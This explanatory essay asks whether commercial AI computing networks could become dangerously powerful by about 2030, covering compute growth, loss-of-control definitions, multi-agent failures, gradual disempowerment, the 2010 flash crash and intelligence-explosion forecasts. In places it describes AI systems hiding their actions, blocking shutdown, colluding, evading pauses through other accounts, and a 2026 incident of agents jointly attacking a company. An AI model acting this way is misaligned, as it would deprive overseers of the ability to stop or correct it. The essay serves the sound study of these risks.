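# Could commercial computing networks become dangerously powerful within a few years?

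## What commercial computing networks are, and what "dangerously powerful" would mean

A commercial computing network is a set of computers that companies own or rent out and that share work over fast links. Examples include the clouds behind most websites and business software, and the newer data centres where companies train and run artificial intelligence. The capacity of these networks has recently grown two- to threefold a year, and they now run large numbers of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

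Experts disagree about whether this could lead, by about 2030, to capabilities that people can no longer control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that some specialists think such an outcome is implausible, while others think it is likely enough to prepare for. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of people using the same words for different dangers.

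### From chips to agents

The network's basic components are chips. AI work consists mostly of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers, and a graphics processing unit (GPU) does many of these operations at once. Nvidia sells most of these chips, but Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

Companies install the chips in data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a research collection from a nonprofit that tracks the industry, describes warehouses that draw as much power as small cities and reports that the largest warehouses go from empty land to operation in under two years. One campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

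Cloud companies, the biggest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out this machinery by the hour or on contracts of several years. Customers don't need to handle the machines or know where they are, which makes it easy to add capacity quickly and rather hard for an outsider to know who is using which chips and for what.

The chips run AI models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called its weights. To train a model, the developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training and inference compete for the same machines. Besides serving customers, inference computing can also improve a model's performance, and Bengio and colleagues report large gains on hard problems from letting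 a model compute for longer before it answers.

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools. Developers surround the model with code, called scaffolding, that gives it a memory, a web browser and a way to run programs. The agent can then buy things, write and run software, or hand parts of the job to other agents. In one system for reviewing research literature, a lead agent splits up the question and sends the parts to specialised agents that work in parallel. Companies have published common protocols that let agents use tools, make payments and exchange messages, so the network now links agents as well as machines.

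### Who owns the machines and who rents them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The best-known AI developers mostly rent theirs. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, and Anthropic rents chiefly from Amazon and Google.

The division between owners and tenants isn't always clear, though. Meta owns an enormous number of chips and rents more from Google. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, has leased a whole data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors or property developers may own part of a site that bears a technology company's name. And when a cloud company runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, OpenAI may have no operational control over those machines. Anyone who wanted to stop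 a particular piece of AI work might have to find several parties that each control a different part of the operation.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest seems to go to smaller developers, image and video generation, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media. The world's total stock of AI chips is therefore a poor guide to the resources behind any one advanced model.

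### How to count computing

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The work in a training run is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. They divide a chip's theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An 8-bit operation uses numbers stored in eight binary digits. Using fewer digits makes calculations faster but less exact.

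Precision can change an answer by a factor of two, as a worked example makes plain. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run it knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that a company wants to repeat a run of that size on 100,000 H100s. At 16-bit precision, which developers commonly use for training, each chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Suppose also that the chips achieve 40% of that speed in practice, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Then:

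time = work ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

= 5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

With 20 million H100s, the same run would take about 17 hours. At 8-bit precision, for which Epoch AI rates the H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second, both times would fall by about half.

Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks 12 to 16 million of them were already running. In practice, nobody could carry out the 17-hour run, because the chips belong to rival companies, sit at many separate sites and have other work to do. Training also proceeds in steps that must follow one another, so beyond some point extra chips stop helping. A single developer's fleet is a more realistic case. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at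 the end of 2025. Under the example's assumptions, that fleet would need a little over eight days for the same run if OpenAI used it for nothing else, but about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference.

### What exponential growth implies

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The usual formula is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the quantity at the start, t the time that has passed, and d the doubling time. After one doubling time the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled; after two it has quadrupled.

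Published growth figures are sometimes doubling times and sometimes yearly factors. For a yearly factor g, the doubling time in months is 12 times the logarithm of 2, divided by the logarithm of g. Growth of 2.5 times a year therefore means a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916, or about nine months.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 16 times |
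| 2.5 times | 9.1 months | 39 times |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 81 times |

The last column shows why people argue over seemingly small differences in the growth rate. After four years, tripling every year produces a total about five times as large as doubling does. The rate also depends on what is counted. In Epoch AI's data, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The formula assumes a constant growth rate, so it is not evidence that the rate will stay constant.

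### Three meanings of "dangerously powerful"

"Dangerously powerful" sometimes refers to one AI system that is more capable than the people overseeing it. Such a system could plan over long periods, hide what it was doing and block attempts to stop it. Researchers disagree on how capable it would have to be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, found some definitions that require an AI far beyond human intelligence and others that require only one capable enough to get its way. Computing capacity affects this danger mainly by limiting how large a model a developer can train.

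A different worry is about very many ordinary AI agents acting at once. If they share the same underlying model, they may all fail in the same way at the same moment, and one agent's error can pass to the next. They might also collude. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged the evidence for such failures in deployed systems to be limited, but expected the risk to grow as multi-agent systems became more common. The relevant computing capacity for this risk is inference capacity, because it determines how many agents can run and how fast.

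"Dangerously powerful" can also describe a network that society depends on too heavily to shut down safely. If hospitals, banks and electricity companies all made their daily decisions through agents in the same few clouds, people could still switch the agents off, but doing so might cause more harm than whatever had gone wrong. This could happen without any machine being clever or hostile. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related argument that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. This danger depends on how far society has reorganized itself around the network, and the number of chips is only a rough indicator of that.

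The dangers can occur together. A capable system would be harder to stop if it ran in thousands of copies, and harder still if a country's payments depended on it. But evidence for one danger is often weak evidence for another. For example, if a model wins a mathematics competition, we learn little about whether a bank could manage without its cloud provider.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". A system that escapes supervision for an afternoon meets only the first condition, so it would not count as loss of control under this definition.

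*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss of control as leaving "no clear path to regaining control", which seems to exclude cases where recovery is possible but ruinously expensive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) keeps the wording of Bengio and colleagues and treats "extremely costly" and "impossible" as separate cases that call for different responses. It adds that even a permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, since people might survive with little say over their own future.

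Dependence fits the definition awkwardly. Bengio and colleagues call it *passive* loss of control when people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens, and they discuss it separately from *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine control. The distinction is useful, but it may be hard to maintain in an emergency. If stopping a misbehaving system means stopping a whole country's payments, regaining control is extremely damaging, whatever the system itself is like.

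Misuse differs from loss of control. A criminal who directs an agent to break into a company's computers may do great damage, but he still controls the agent. The two can overlap, since a person might deliberately instruct an AI to evade all control, or release one built to act on its own. Such a case counts as loss of control if nobody can direct or stop the system afterwards.

Accidents that are soon contained also fall short. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files and the operator shuts it down and restores them from a backup. Stix and colleagues would call this a *deviation*, because it causes harm or inconvenience below the US government's threshold for events of national significance. They reserve *bounded* loss of control for great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and *strict* loss of control for human extinction. They grade events by severity and by persistence,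 meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Persistence is probably more useful for judging early incidents, because a small event that people repeatedly fail to stop may be a worse sign than a large one that ends when somebody shuts the system down.

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for the active kind: an AI system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the access and permissions to do harm. More computing helps to supply the capabilities but does not by itself create the propensity. People still decide where to deploy AI, although cheap and plentiful computing tempts them to deploy it in more places. Even a perfect forecast of computing capacity would therefore settle only part of the argument.

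### Where the views part

One view is that the network as a whole is the danger, because many agents on linked machines could together do things that no single model could do and no single operator could stop. Another is that growing computing capacity will soon produce models that are more capable than their overseers and beyond human control. A third view, opposed to both, is that physical and economic limits will slow the growth and ordinary safeguards will contain any problems in the meantime.

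They part on five questions:

- Will computing capacity keep growing exponentially until about 2030?
- How much additional capability does additional computing buy?
- Does AI research now speed itself up, so that capability could grow faster than the stock of machines?
- Have AI agents already acted beyond their operators' control, in the incidents of 2026 or before?
- Could people switch the machines off, and would they do it in time?

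## The view that the network as a whole is the danger

In the older version of this view, a large enough computer network becomes intelligent by itself. In the newer version, the many AI agents running on the network, without it ever becoming a mind, together cause harm that nobody intended and nobody can easily stop.

### Vinge's waking network

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented the older version at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. His published essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), lists four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Researchers might build superhumanly intelligent computers, biologists might improve the human brain, or people might become so closely joined to their computers that the combination counted as superhuman. The fourth possibility is that large networks, together with their users, might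 "wake up".

Vinge based his timing on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades and which he expected to keep improving. Three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depended on further improvement. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so the period he forecast still has a few years left.

Vinge didn't think hardware would be enough, though. He expected many false starts with the software, so he expected self-aware machines only after computers had become substantially more powerful than a brain. He also described how his forecast might fail. At a workshop in 1992, some participants had put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others thought they might be ten billion times too weak. If the second estimate was right, Vinge wrote, progress in hardware might level off and no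 computer system would ever become self-aware.

The essay doesn't explain how a network would wake up. Vinge suggested only that if small networked computers were everywhere, people might feel that their machines had suddenly come to life as a whole. His longer discussion of networks is mostly about people who think better together because computers connect them, which is more plausible and much less alarming than a machine becoming conscious overnight.

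### Idle computers for sale

By 2000, home computers had shown that they could handle large computing tasks together. More than two million people had joined SETI@home, a project that searched radio-telescope data for signals from other civilisations. Its software ran when a computer was idle and processed one piece of data at a time, so the machines had to contact only a central server, not each other. Another volunteer project, distributed.net, cracked encryption keys with the power of 160,000 home computers working around the clock, according to *Power to the PC* (Pescovitz, 2000).

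Companies then tried to make money from this. Wallich (2000), in *Wholesale Computation*, counted more than a dozen startups that hoped to buy spare computing time from the public and resell it. ProcessTree planned to pay each owner between $100 and $1,000 a year and sell a year of work by a typical processor for about $1,500, less than a fifth of what the same work cost on a supercomputer. Popular Power thought $60 to $200 a year would be enough to attract people.

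One of these startups, Vastmind, was directly connected to the idea of superhuman machines. Aaron Davidson and David Gobel founded it after discussions on two mailing lists, one for the Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, and one for the Singularitarians, who wanted to bring about the event that Vinge had described. In his launch notice, which the Foresight Institute's *Vastmind* reproduced, Davidson wrote that he wanted to be ready to supply the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that hoped to build a self-improving AI, when it needed serious computing power. Vastmind's first projects were more modest. Its machines were to build a library of opening moves for the board game Lines of Action, and perhaps to solve a small version of another game, Hex.

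Adam Beberg, who had founded distributed.net, changed his mind during 2000 about the market for computers' spare capacity. In April he told Pescovitz that corporations would pay people for it. By November he was predicting that nobody would make money reselling it, because there would be too many sellers and too few buyers, and firms wouldn't trust strangers' machines with confidential code and data. He thought the only real market was inside companies' own networks.

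He was right about households but wrong about resale. Cloud companies now rent out enormous amounts of computing, but from their own data centres. The network in 2026 is therefore much more concentrated than the one people imagined in 2000. This makes it easier to run large AI models on the network and easier to find the machines.

### Early objections

The Singularitarians had their own doubts about using the Internet as a giant computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who ran their mailing list, once intended to run a self-improving AI on machines all over the Internet. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) reported that he had abandoned this part of the plan, mainly because a project that needed the public's computers would attract protest and regulation. He also thought that too many things could go wrong. He proposed instead to rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of perhaps a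 couple of million dollars.

Yudkowsky expected AI to require a tremendous amount of original design, not just a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. That claim has held up rather poorly, since developers have made much of their recent progress with fairly general training methods and very large amounts of computing. He also made a prediction more relevant to networks, that a worldwide pool of AI programs exchanging useful tricks would use a huge amount of computing power without becoming more intelligent than the best program on any single machine. He still wanted precautions in case he was wrong.

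Others objected on technical grounds. On the Extropians' circle of mailing lists, one correspondent suggested that a clever enough protocol would let the Internet's machines outdo any government's computers. Eugene Leitl (1999) disagreed in *Re: IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)*, pointing out that the existing protocols were good enough and that the real obstacles were bandwidth (how much data a connection carries per second) and latency (how long a message takes to arrive). Latency matters because a processor running at a billion cycles a second goes through 30 million cycles while it waits 30 milliseconds for an answer. If every step of a calculation depends on results from a machine in another house, the machines spend nearly all their time waiting.

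Samantha Atkins raised the same difficulty three years later. She doubted that spare computing capacity could produce a superintelligence by itself, and thought the delays would be crippling even for an excellent team with a well-planned design. Leitl replied in *Re: SECURITY: Kaaza* (Leitl, 2002), agreeing that a superintelligence would not emerge spontaneously and would take a very large engineering effort. But he now thought latency was a weaker obstacle than Atkins supposed. Many tasks could run for a day without any contact between machines, each machine could hold a larger part of the whole so that fewer messages had to travel, and networks were getting faster. He concluded that people were very probably safe for the time being but that the danger would increase, and he wanted computers to be better protected against being hijacked in large numbers.

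Companies have since solved much of the latency problem by putting the machines in the same building and connecting them with very fast links. The point about engineering has held up better, since every advanced AI model so far has come from a team that set out to train one.

### Testing the hardware argument

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need to perform about 10^14 operations a second to match a human brain. He worked out how much computing it would take to imitate the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and scaled the result up to the size of the brain. His estimate makes it possible to test the idea that enough hardware would become conscious.

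A single Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, ten times Moravec's figure. But the units differ. Moravec counted the instructions of an ordinary processor, which might add two numbers, fetch one from memory or decide what to do next. An AI chip's rating counts only additions and multiplications, at low precision and at the chip's theoretical top speed. The comparison is probably good to within a factor of ten or so. A strict conversion might therefore bring one H100 down to about one of Moravec's brains, but a data centre with 100,000 of them would still equal about 100,000 brains.

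The 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025 would, by this measure, supply the raw arithmetic of about 200 million brains. Yet a chip does nothing until somebody loads software onto it, and nothing intelligent until that software includes a trained model. Moravec's estimate may be much too low, as some participants at the 1992 workshop would have said. But if the number of operations were enough to produce intelligence, we would expect at least some sign of it arising spontaneously in machines that exceed his estimate by so much. More hardware matters because it lets people train and run more capable models, but it gives us no reason to expect the network to become intelligent on its own.

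### Harm without a mind

The newer version of the view avoids this problem because it starts with agents that people have deliberately built and deployed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than 40 researchers, argues that groups of agents can fail even when each agent does what its owner wants. It divides these failures into three kinds, based on the agents' goals and whether they are supposed to cooperate.

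*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues used one AI model to describe road scenes and two others to decide how to drive. They trained one driving model to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, following Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only 2 of 40. The experimenters built the clash into the test, so the failure rate can't be used to estimate how often real agents would clash. But the experiment shows that two agents can each follow their own rules correctly and still block the road.

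*Conflict* covers cases in which agents with different goals reach a worse result than they could have by cooperating. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a benchmark in which AI agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Its developers tested 15 language models, and even the best kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. When one agent took too much, the others often took more as well. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less prone to overuse.

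The third kind is *collusion*, in which agents cooperate when they are supposed to compete. The standard example is pricing software that keeps prices high, and Hammond and colleagues use the German petrol market as a case study.

Progress in AI could affect these failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. They warn that conflict and collusion could become worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing a goal that differs from everyone else's. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user could decide later where to eat. If thousands of people had such an assistant, the restaurants would be fully booked but half empty. Making each assistant more obedient wouldn't help, because it would already be doing what its user wanted.

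Mistakes can also accumulate. Suppose a job passes through 100 agents, and each handles its part correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the whole job succeeds only about 37% of the time. Companies can add agents that check the work, but the benefit depends on whether the checkers make different mistakes. Three independent checkers that each miss one error in ten will all miss the same error only one time in a thousand. If all three are copies of one model and tend to miss the same errors, they may all miss it one time in ten, as often as a single checker would.

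Most of this evidence comes from small experiments, and it is hard to know how well the results apply to the very large numbers of agents now running in commercial data centres. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues criticised developers for testing their systems in isolation and called for open-ended simulations of many agents. There still seem to be no controlled measurements of populations of thousands. One of the more informative cases was an accident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

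### General ability from many specialists

A group of agents might also become more capable than any of its members. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any task that humans routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of many agents, none of which is generally intelligent.

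Their example is a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines the results. Together they can produce a report that none of them could have produced alone. On a larger scale, agents could find each other through public directories and buy the skills they lack. They might also hire people for narrow jobs, such as physical work, while keeping control of the overall plan.

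Tomašev and colleagues think this arrangement makes economic sense, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks and the most advanced model is too expensive to use for everything. They suggest that the group's abilities may grow with the number of agents and the density of their interactions, as long as there is enough computing capacity to run them. If so, commercial networks could become more capable as they grow. A thousand agents can form about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand can form about 50 million. Most of those pairs will have no reason to interact, and the network will stay sparse if agents remain awkward to connect. But a better program for assigning tasks could suddenly raise the group's abilities, and nobody might notice at first because there would be no single new model to test.

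The argument is a hypothesis, and the financial report is weak support for it, because one capable agent with a web browser and a way to run code could do all four jobs. A patchwork is most useful if individual models remain very uneven, so that each lacks skills that others have. If developers instead produce one model that is good at nearly everything, the danger is better described as many copies of that model. It also isn't obvious that exchanging skills produces new ones, which was Yudkowsky's doubt about his worldwide pool. Tomašev and colleagues sensibly propose testing whether groups of agents can routinely solve problems that none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They don't report that any group has passed this test.

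Tomašev and colleagues also argue that many agents may be easier to govern than one very capable model, which counts against the idea that networks are especially dangerous. People can watch and regulate what agents send to each other, whereas a single model's reasoning is hidden inside it. They would give every agent an identity tied to a legal owner, keep records that nobody can alter, and require agents to deposit money that they would lose for misbehaving. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or halt activity when it became too frantic.

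Most of these measures assume that the agents work in a controlled market, separated from the open Internet and from real financial systems. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that this separation is difficult, because agents are valuable largely for their ability to affect the outside world. They also note that safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Companies already let agents browse the web, spend money and write to other people's systems, so they are building a rather different network from the controlled one that might be easier to govern.

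### Losing influence without a takeover

One can worry about the network without expecting collusion, accidents or general intelligence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over their own societies through a long series of ordinary business and political decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that economies and governments serve human needs partly because they depend on people. A company needs people to do its work and buy its products, and a government needs them to pay taxes. In the United States, workers receive around 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up nearly 70% of the economy. Voting and consumer choice also give people influence, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is much of the reason that economies and governments serve us, and that we tend to overlook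 it because we have never lived without it.

If AI became better and cheaper than people at nearly all mental work, companies that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose money to companies that didn't. Wages would fall as a share of income, so businesses would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Those who gained from the change could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder to reverse. All of this could happen without anyone planning it and without AI systems seeking power. People might remain fairly rich but lose their influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably.

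This resembles what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, but it covers a whole society. The argument depends on AI replacing people across most of the economy. That is its weakest point, at least as a warning about the next few years, because large institutions usually change slowly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume, openly or not, that technical progress will continue without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that the process would finish by 2030. It could begin by then, and the early stages would be hard to distinguish from ordinary economic growth.

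### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The financial market crash of 6 May 2010 is a real example of fast automated systems doing serious damage together. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the crash almost second by second.

Prices were already moving sharply that day because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a large mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program's target was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

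At first, high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts. These firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they prefer not to hold anything for long. About ten minutes later they began to sell, often to one another, and the same contracts passed rapidly from firm to firm. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) explains that the fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

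A small example shows why this was dangerous. Suppose fast traders pass the same 1,000 contracts among themselves ten times in a minute. That creates a volume of 10,000, although nobody has bought anything to keep. The market looks busy, so the fund's program sells another 900 contracts. The traders then have more to pass around, the volume rises again, and the program sells still more.

From 2:41 to just before 2:45:28, the price of the E-mini fell by more than 5%, according to excerpts from the official report that Mother Jones (2010) printed. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. Since 2:32, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings had sold about 80,000 contracts in total, while investors who wanted to increase theirs had bought only about 50,000, which left about 30,000 without a long-term buyer.

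At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price began to recover. FOW's trade-press report *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* states that the fund's program went on selling until 2:51, but by then the market was rising. The exchange had ended the fall without correcting or identifying the program that helped cause it.

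The pause did not end the trouble everywhere, because traders who profit from price differences between markets had already carried the disruption from the E-mini to other markets. From about 2:45, buyers disappeared for many individual shares too. At its worst, the Dow Jones index was down about 9%, though it soon recovered much of the loss. Some people have since blamed deliberate manipulation as well, but Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit. The official account does not require any program to have been cleverer than its owners, and the fund's program was so simple that it ignored the price of what it was selling.

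### Failure and repair

The crash is good evidence that interacting machines can produce results that nobody wanted. It is also good evidence for the main objection to this view, that such failures are common and people usually repair them. The market recovered much of its loss the same afternoon, and drivers long ago agreed on which side of the road to use. Small failures tend to come before large ones, which gives engineers and regulators a chance to learn. There is no obvious reason why networks of AI agents should be an exception.

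Supporters of this view can reply that the repair in 2010 depended on favourable conditions. The fall in prices was obvious, all E-mini trading went through one exchange with an automatic pause already in place, and none of the programs tried to get around the pause. A group of AI agents might be spread over several companies' clouds, with no single operator able to pause them all. The agents might continue their work through other accounts, or perform services that people couldn't do without for long. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to repair, because it might happen without anything visibly breaking. The economy could look healthy by the usual measures while the people who might have corrected its course lost the power to do so.

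This reply shows that we can't take repair for granted, but neither it nor the existing experiments, which are too small, show that an irreparable failure is likely by 2030. Measuring how long operators take to notice and stop failures involving many agents would be a more direct test. If that time grew with the number of agents, the objection would be much weaker. If it stayed short, the danger would look more like the other hazards of complicated technology.

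## The view that growing capacity will soon produce AI beyond human control

Even if engineers fixed every fault in how agents interact, they could still face the danger of a model becoming more capable than the people in charge of it. People who expect this soon see the commercial network mainly as the place where companies make such models and then run them in great numbers.

### The argument step by step

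The argument depends on five claims, from which the sixth is supposed to follow:

1. Companies will keep adding computing capacity at close to the recent rate.
2. More capacity will buy more capable models, and more copies of them.
3. AI will take over AI research, so capability will grow faster than the stock of machines.
4. The resulting systems will be too capable, too fast and too numerous for people to check or overpower.
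5. These systems will not reliably have the goals that their developers intended.
6. People will therefore lose control of them within a few years.

The first four claims are fairly ordinary empirical claims. People can count chips, test models and time research projects, even if they disagree about where the trends lead. The claim about goals is harder to test because it concerns how a system would behave once nobody could stop it, and researchers can't safely run that experiment. They can test weaker models instead, but a weak model might behave well only because it would gain nothing by misbehaving.

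Without the claim about goals, the conclusion doesn't follow, because very capable systems would do what their developers wanted and we would have to worry about the developers instead. The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that nobody slows the process down in time. We can learn little about this from the best-known forecasts, because their authors deliberately assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

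### Counting AI workers

The claim that capacity buys numbers has a simple calculation behind it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, estimated how fast a company's AI workforce could grow. (His guest was the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who is not related to him.) He assumed that computing at the leading companies grows four- to fivefold a year, while the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three. The two effects multiply:

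growth in copies = growth in computing × fall in computing per copy

= 4 × 3 to 5 × 3 = 12 to 15 times a year

Patel rounded this down to ten. He assumed that OpenAI has the equivalent of 10 million AI workers this year, and projected later years from that figure.

| | At 10 times a year | At 12 times a year | At 15 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
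| After one year | 100 million | 120 million | 150 million |
| After two years | 1 billion | 1.4 billion | 2.3 billion |
| After three years | 10 billion | 17 billion | 34 billion |

Within three years, a single company would have more AI workers than the world has people, a little over 8 billion. Patel called this very plausible by the end of the decade. His starting figure is a guess, but an error in it would not change the timing much. If the true number is 5 million, tenfold annual growth makes up the difference in under four months.

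The growth rate matters far more, and there are several reasons to think the estimate is too high. One is that the threefold gain usually refers to the computation needed to train a model, while the number of copies depends on the computation needed to run it. By a common rule of thumb, developers divide extra training computation equally between a larger model and more data. A model that needs a third of the training computation is then smaller, and takes less computation to run, by a factor of only about 1.7 (the square root of three). The number of copies would grow by a factor of seven to nine each year instead of 12 to 15, although other techniques can also reduce the computation needed to run a model.

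Companies also rarely keep running last year's model. Suppose a company's computing grows 4.5-fold a year, but each year it switches to a new model that needs twice as much computing per word and writes 1.5 times as many words of reasoning per task. The number of workers it can run then grows by a factor of 4.5 ÷ (2 × 1.5), or 1.5, each year, so 10 million workers become 34 million after three years. If the company also halves the share of its machines that run these workers, because it needs the rest for training, it ends up with 17 million, about a thousandth of the 17 billion in the table.

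The supply of chips is another limit. Dylan Patel doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic could keep tripling their electrical capacity through 2028, because they would have to take 70 to 80% of the capacity the industry added that year.

These corrections don't refute the argument, though. A company that runs 17 million much better workers may be more powerful than one that runs billions of mediocre ones, and Dwarkesh Patel himself allowed that growth might go into intelligence instead of numbers. The more serious weakness is that the workers are hypothetical. Patel said that today's models can't yet do a full job, so his 10 million is the number of workers the machines could run if the models were good enough. The calculation doesn't show when they will be.

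### Handing over the research

The first job that matters for this argument is AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasons for concern. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to a summary by GovAI, a research institute, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. If AI could do their jobs, companies could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions more workers. Those copies would build better AI, which would do still more research, and years of progress might take months or less.

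Chan and colleagues call this an "intelligence explosion" but don't claim that it is certain. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on the paper, lists three things that might prevent it: a shortage of hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, and diminishing returns, since each new discovery may take more work than the last. Chan and colleagues think preliminary evidence points towards a feedback loop strong enough to overcome such obstacles.

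The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has put dates on the process. It is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during that year. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August the three forecasters were still far apart, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported:

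| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

One of their simpler methods shows where such dates come from. It starts with "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method takes uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals:

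months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is May 2028 when counted from August 2026.

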